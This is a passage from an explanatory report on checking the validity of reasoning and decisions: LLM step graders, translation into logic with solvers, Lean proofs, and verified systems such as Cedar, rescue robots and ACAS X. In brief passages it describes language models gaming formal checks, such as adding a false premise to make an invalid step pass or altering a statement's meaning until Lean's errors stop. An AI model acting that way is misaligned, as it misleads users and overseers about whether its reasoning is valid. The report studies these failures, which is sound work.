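If a proof contains an error, the main part of the reward in step 4 is the share of correct steps the grader accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it catches. If the proof has both kinds of step, this part of the reward is therefore zero for a grader that accepts every step or rejects every step.

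The method produced 152,005 labels without human work. It raised the small model's score on LeanPRM-Bench from 48.2 to 74.7, compared with 60.3 for the same model trained on human labels from easier problems. But the labels are imperfect. Claude Opus 5 checked 60 steps labeled as having one of the two most common kinds of mathematical error and judged 26 of them sound.

A step grader reduces the number of invalid steps that reach the user, and it can pick the best of several attempts. But the grader is also a language model, and no one has proved it sound, so its approval is evidence that a step is valid but doesn't guarantee it.

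### Translating the argument into logic

A solver can check validity much more reliably than a model. In systems such as Logic-LM and LINC (both 2023), the work has two stages:

1. A language model translates the premises and the question into logical formulas.
2. A solver or theorem prover decides whether the premises entail the conclusion. 

For Mr Lee, the formulas would encode that taking warfarin implies having blood tests and that he has blood tests. The solver would find a case where both are true but he doesn't take warfarin, so it would reject the conclusion that he does. This removes the invalid step, except in the rare cases where the solver has a bug.

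The translation can still be wrong. If the model reverses the first premise to "blood tests imply warfarin", the solver will correctly derive from it the same false conclusion, that Mr Lee takes warfarin. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this reversal among the known kinds of translation error, along with missing negations, swapped names, and premises the model left out or made up.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check an existing chain of reasoning instead of replacing it. For each step, their method works as follows:

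1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far. If it does, the method reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 checks whether those statements entail the formula. If they do, the method accepts the step.
4. Otherwise, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the source text or in common sense. If the premise fits with the earlier statements and makes the step follow, the method accepts both. If not, it reports the step as ungrounded.

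In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This follows once the method adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. They write that the method would report a contradiction if the step were "at most 15" instead. That is a mistake, because a child can be both at most 15 and at most 18. The step doesn't follow from the premises, so by their own procedure it is ungrounded.

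In step 4, the language model can also hide an invalid inference by adding a false premise. For example, it could support the conclusion about Mr Lee by adding the premise that everyone with regular blood tests takes warfarin. This would make the inference valid, but the premise is false. Another model can optionally check whether each premise is acceptable, and the user can read the list of premises.

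With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, the method had the following results:

| Type of question | Chains accepted | Correct answers among accepted chains | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rules and facts | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Reasoning chains that the method accepts are more likely to end in a correct answer, though only slightly more likely for biomedical questions, and the method rejects most chains. The figures measure whether the answers are correct, not whether the steps are valid, so an accepted chain that reaches the correct answer through invalid steps counts as a success.

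Amazon, where most of the VeriCoT researchers work, also sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answers with rules taken from a customer's documents. A vendor's accuracy figure for such a service depends on the documents used in its tests, and a customer's documents may be harder to translate into rules. The figure should be treated as unverified until someone independent has tested the service.

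### How often translations are wrong

Some bad translations are easy to catch because they are not valid formulas. Of 3,000 model-written translations in *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 were malformed. Errors of meaning are harder to find. Two small models used as judges accepted more than 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. "Some nurse checks every patient" may mean that one nurse checks all the patients, or that each patient has a nurse who checks them. A solver will accept a formula for either meaning.

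Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured errors of meaning in translations of 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They first checked whether Lean could read each translation, and then had language models grade whether it matched the original. Reviewers examined the translations that Lean could read but the graders rejected, to see which were really wrong. The percentages are shares of all 227 statements:

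| System | Lean could read | Graders accepted | Errors confirmed among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

People reviewed the rejections for GPT-5.2 with tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rest, so Opus 5.5 helped judge its own translations. According to their review, the grader was wrong far more often than the translator for the two newest models. Their true error rates may be higher than the table suggests, because nobody reviewed the translations that the grader accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

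Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 but also led to many of its mistakes. When it could see them and had no other tools, the number of its translations that compiled in Lean rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the graders accepted 127, up from 45, and rejected 76, up from 9. A model that keeps changing a statement until the error messages stop may also change what the statement means.

One of the errors concerned sets of matrices (square tables of numbers). The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. This assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The translation left that assumption out, and Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation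 is false even though it looks like the original.

The rates depend heavily on the test. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) argues that flaws in two widely used datasets have given a misleading picture of how well models translate into logic. Checking a translation is difficult even with a correct one to compare it against, because a statement can have several correct translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) concludes that no automated system can confirm a translation with high certainty.

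### Writing the proof in Lean

A model can also write the whole proof in Lean. Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, unless the kernel itself has a bug. If a person has written or checked the formal statement, mistranslation in the rest of the proof does no harm, because the kernel checks only the Lean version.

The main drawback of requiring formal proofs is that models often fail to find them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 proved 17% of 41 recent research results in Lean. An expert had checked the formal statements of these results. The model answered 74% of a related set of research questions that required only a final answer. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), which uses graduate-level problems, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 33.5%, though stronger models have appeared since. These are failures of completeness, in which the model can't find a proof and the user gets no theorem,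 whereas a model writing in ordinary language can always produce something that looks like a proof.

Outside mathematics, someone still has to translate the premises into Lean. Lean's kernel would reject the backward step about Mr Lee, but if the model reversed a premise during translation, the kernel would accept a valid proof from that reversed premise.

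## Proving a decision procedure against its specification

A valid argument is only one part of a decision. When someone asks to open a patient's file, a hospital's access system has to find the rules and facts that apply, evaluate them and turn the results into "allow" or "deny". A mistake at any of these stages can produce a wrong decision, so a proof has to cover the whole procedure. The goal is to show that, for every input x,

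implementation(x) = specification(x)

If the specification permits several decisions for the same input, the implementation must choose one of them. The most direct proof of this is about the code itself, as researchers have done for some planners. Developers of larger systems often prove a result about something simpler, such as a model of the code, and then have to show that it also holds for the deployed system.

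### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Each rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids something. A hospital might write two policies:

- Permit anyone on the ward team to open the ward's records.
- Forbid anyone who is off shift to open any records.

When Ana asks to open a record, Cedar's engine works in three steps:

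1. It checks whether the conditions of each policy hold for her request.
2. It lists the permitting policies whose conditions hold and, separately, the forbidding ones.
3. It allows the request if the first list has at least one entry and the second has none. Otherwise it denies the request.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how the developers check that the engine follows this specification. They wrote the specification as a 1,673-line program in Lean, so they can both run it and prove theorems about it. The production code is a separate program in Rust. It is longer, at 15,693 lines, partly because it also contains optimisations and detailed error messages.

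The developers proved several properties of the Lean model, including these two:

- **Deny by default:** if no permitting policy's conditions hold, Cedar denies the request.
- **Forbid overrides permit:** if any forbidding policy's conditions hold, Cedar denies the request.

Both follow from step 3. A single entry in the forbidding list makes the test for "allow" fail, whatever the permitting list contains. The developers also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference, so Cedar can't have the hidden dependence on rule order that Preece and Shinghal found at Bell Canada. The hardest proof was about the validator, which checks policies for certain mistakes before anyone uses them.

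These theorems apply only to the Lean model, so the developers use differential testing to check that the Rust code behaves the same way. Every day they run both programs on millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, and investigate any difference in their outputs. They also test some properties of the Rust code directly, especially in parts that have no Lean model, such as the policy parser.

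| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

All four bugs found by proof were in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because such inputs are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The developers found it because Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it finishes, and they could not complete that proof.

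Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that testing missed. One was in the Rust code for the operator `in`, which determines whether a person belongs to a group. A policy about the ward team depends on this operator, so an error there could give the wrong people access. A large set of random inputs can also be less varied than expected. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false".

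The developers could have avoided the gap between model and code by using the Lean program in production. It was faster in tests, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust code. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the C code it generates is hard to debug. They also judged that tools for verifying Rust directly were not ready. That judgement may be out of date, since Philipp's AI agents have used one of those tools, Verus, to verify their Rust checkers.

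*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) instead generates the enforcement code from the specification, with a proof that the two correspond. The tradeoff is that its language can express fewer policies than Cedar's.

### Proofs about the policies

A correct engine still gives the wrong people access if the policies are wrong. AWS has therefore added tools that analyse policies, including one that checks whether a new set of policies allows any request that the old set did not. The tool translates this question into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a request exists, and passes the formula to an SMT solver. If the solver finds a solution, the tool turns it into a concrete request that a developer can examine.

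*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that analyses of this kind neither miss a counterexample nor report a false one, as long as the solver is correct. Writing the programs took 158 hours, and proving them correct took 505. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and in the handling of errors. Once these foundations existed, writing five analyses and proving them correct took one working day.

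The solver remains in the trusted base. AWS runs a Rust version of the analyses and tests it against the Lean version every day, but these tests can't expose a solver error that affects both versions.

AWS says it now also uses Cedar to restrict what AI agents may do in one of its services. The Cedar engine is separate from the agent's language model, so it can block any action that the policies don't permit, whatever the model outputs.

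### Agents that act on beliefs

Cedar decides each request from data the application supplies. A robot must keep choosing what to do as its sensors send new information, some of it wrong. A programmer can write the software for such a robot as a belief–desire–intention agent. The agent's beliefs are the statements it currently treats as true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer writes plans that specify what the agent does when it has certain goals and beliefs.

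Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the example of two robots at a collapsed building. One searches a grid of squares for a buried person. The other receives the location and lifts the rubble. For the lifting robot, they verified the following property:

B(person at x, y) ⇒ ◇(I(free the person) ∨ B(the person is free))

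Here B means "the robot believes", I means "the robot intends", ∨ means "or", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". If the robot believes that a person is at a certain place, it will eventually intend to free that person, unless it comes to believe that the person is already free.

They checked this with a model checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual program:

1. It starts the program and continues until the program asks for information from its sensors or from another robot.
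2. It picks one of the possible inputs, such as "there is a person here" or "there is no person here", and lets the program continue.
3. It later returns to the same point and tries the other inputs.
4. It reports an error if the property fails in any of the resulting runs.

Suppose the searching robot mistakes a warm pipe for a person and sends the pipe's location. The lifting robot will believe the message and intend to free someone who isn't there. The property still holds, because it concerns only what the robot believes and intends. AJPF tries the input "there is a person here" without any record of whether a person is there. The property would fail if the program believed that someone was trapped but did nothing because no plan applied. The proof therefore rules out this error in the robot's reasoning but not errors in its information.

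The opposite sensor error is more dangerous. The searching robot marks a square as empty if it is there and doesn't believe that it sees a person, so if its sensor misses a buried person, it will mark every square as empty and leave. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty, and this property still holds when the sensor fails. As with negation as failure, the program treats a missing observation as evidence that nobody is there.

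To prove anything about the real person, Dennis and colleagues had to add assumptions. They proved that the searching robot will eventually find the person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays in one square. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because someone who moves could always be in a square that the robot is not searching. These assumptions are explicit, so a user can judge whether they hold in a particular building, whereas in a detailed simulation they might be hidden in the code.

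The example used a grid of only nine squares. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) point out that running every possible path of a program takes a lot of computation. They translate a simpler kind of agent into a probabilistic model for PRISM, which can calculate how likely the agent is to succeed. The calculated probability depends on the user's estimates of how often sensors and actions fail, and on PRISM's numerical accuracy.

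Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose the same kind of agent for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. The agent would make the main decisions, while neural networks would do narrower jobs such as recognising objects. The paper presents a design and reports no new proofs. The design would let an inspector ask why the rover can't go to a particular place. The agent would test the instruction without carrying it out, and might answer that the place is too close to a drum. This checks one case at a time, whereas a model checker could cover every case in its model.

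### Checking an aircraft's table of advice

ACAS X warns pilots about possible collisions and tells them whether to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed the advice that best balances safety against unnecessary alarms. The result is a table of scores too large for anyone to read.

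Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table during development. They counted two aircraft as nearly colliding if they came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their method had three steps:

1. For each piece of advice, they derived a formula for its safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice avoids a near collision.
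2. They proved these formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions.
3. At each point in the table, they checked whether the advice was safe according to the formula. If it was not, but other available advice was, they recorded a counterexample.

In a simple case, we can work out the edge of a safe region by hand. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and another approaches head-on at the same height, so that the distance between them shrinks by 800 feet per second. The advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot responds immediately, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity:

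1. The aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after about 3.1 seconds, by which time it has climbed 39 feet.
2. It climbs the other 61 feet that it needs in about 2.45 seconds.
3. During these 5.55 seconds, the aircraft come about 4,440 feet closer. They must still be 500 feet apart at the end, so they have to start at least 4,940 feet apart.

The advice is safe at 6,000 feet but not at 4,000 feet, because at 4,000 feet the climbing aircraft would be only about 70 feet higher when the two came within 500 feet of each other.

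Jeannin and colleagues checked 648,591,384,375 points, which was feasible because each check needs only simple arithmetic. They found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points for pilots who take three seconds to respond and at 2.4% for pilots who respond immediately. The other points include cases where no available advice was provably safe. The percentages don't measure the risk of a collision, because the table has more points for dangerous situations and doesn't record how often each situation occurs.

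In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, was descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the first aircraft would have been about 740 feet above the second by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally. If its pilot followed the table's advice not to climb, the first aircraft would level off and nearly collide with the other about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve this part of the system.

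In another case, the same advice led to a near collision if the pilot took three seconds to respond and climbed faster in the meantime. In two others, the table gave no advice when it was needed. One of these involved an aircraft 150 feet away horizontally and descending from 1,000 feet above. If the lower pilot climbed for one second before receiving advice to descend, the two aircraft could no longer keep the required distance.

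Many of the counterexamples would not have led to a near collision in practice. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the same advice indefinitely, but ACAS X can change its advice every second and would often have corrected the problem. In other ways the model is too optimistic, because it assumes perfect sensors and aircraft that fly in straight lines horizontally. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes one restriction by letting both pilots make their own decisions.

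Jeannin and colleagues also suggest using the safe regions during flight. A small program would check each piece of advice from the table and replace it if it was outside its safe region. The table could then contain errors without endangering the aircraft, provided the assumptions about flight held and safe advice was available.

### Cost and coverage

| | Cedar | Rescue robots | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
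| What the proof covers | The Lean model | The robots' choices, given their beliefs | Safe regions in a model of flight |
| Connection to the real system | Random tests | The model checker runs the program | Comparison at nearly every point in the table |
| Main cost | 5,714 lines of proof | Computing time | Expert proofs and 649 billion checks |
| Not verified | Rust code on untested inputs | Sensors, motors and larger grids | Advice between the table's points, turns and later corrections |

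None of these projects proves that a complete system makes the right decision for every input. The robot example comes closest to checking the code itself, but its properties describe only some of the robot's behaviour. Cedar's model specifies every access decision, but the developers have tested, not proved, that the Rust code agrees with it. The ACAS X comparison covers nearly every point in the table, but between points the system calculates its advice from the scores at the surrounding points, and it can give advice that is not the best choice at any of those points.

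The amount of work also differs when the system changes. Cedar's developers have to extend their model and proofs whenever they add a feature to the language. Adding support for dates and times took 26 days of work on the main model and its proofs, and another eight on the policy analyses. The safe regions for ACAS X do not depend on the table, so researchers can check a new version of the table without writing a new proof.

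### Is the specification right?

A decision procedure can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is incomplete or mistaken. An engine that denied every request would satisfy both of the Cedar properties described above, but would be useless to a hospital. The full Lean model rules out such an engine because it requires Cedar to allow a request when a permitting policy applies and no forbidding policy does. No proof can establish whether the model describes what Cedar should do, so someone still has to judge that.

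People can review the specification, which is easier when it is short. Cedar's Lean model is about a tenth as long as the Rust code, and the rule that combines permitting and forbidding policies takes only a few lines. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the system's requirements. As Robodebt showed, such review helps only if the reviewers know the requirements from a source other than the system's owners.

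*AutoCedar* (2026) measures how much a reviewed specification helps when a language model writes Cedar policies. The system derives a formal target from reviewed documents and links each part of the target to its source sentences. The model then revises its policy until Cedar's tools confirm that it meets the target. The system succeeded on all 221 tasks that already came with a formal target. In a separate test of how well it captured the user's intentions, its policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly. These results suggest that getting the target right is harder than writing a policy that meets it.

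Developers can also test a specification on cases where they know the right answer, and differential testing sometimes exposes mistakes in the specification. In one case, Cedar's Lean model rejected a valid internet address that the Rust code accepted. In another, the two programs measured the length of text differently, and the developers removed the length feature because they concluded it would confuse users.

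An earlier version of a policy can also serve as a test. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose policy lets people see their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. Because a forbidding policy overrides a permitting one, owners can no longer see their own private photos. Cedar would enforce the new policies as written, but comparing them with the old policy reveals the mistake.

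Proving simple properties reduces how much people have to review. The formula for ACAS X's safe regions has many cases, and few people could tell by reading it whether it is right. The theorem connects it to a statement any pilot can understand, namely that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Reviewers then need to examine only this statement and the assumptions about flight.

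Even a simple property like "forbid overrides permit" can be misread. Suppose a hospital forbids access to records whose `restricted` field is true, but a programmer types `restrcted`. No record has a field with that name, so the policy causes an error when evaluated, and Cedar ignores policies that cause errors. If another policy permits access, Cedar will allow access to a restricted record. This does not violate the property, because the forbidding policy's conditions never held. Cedar's validator can catch the misspelling, but only if the hospital runs it before using the policy.
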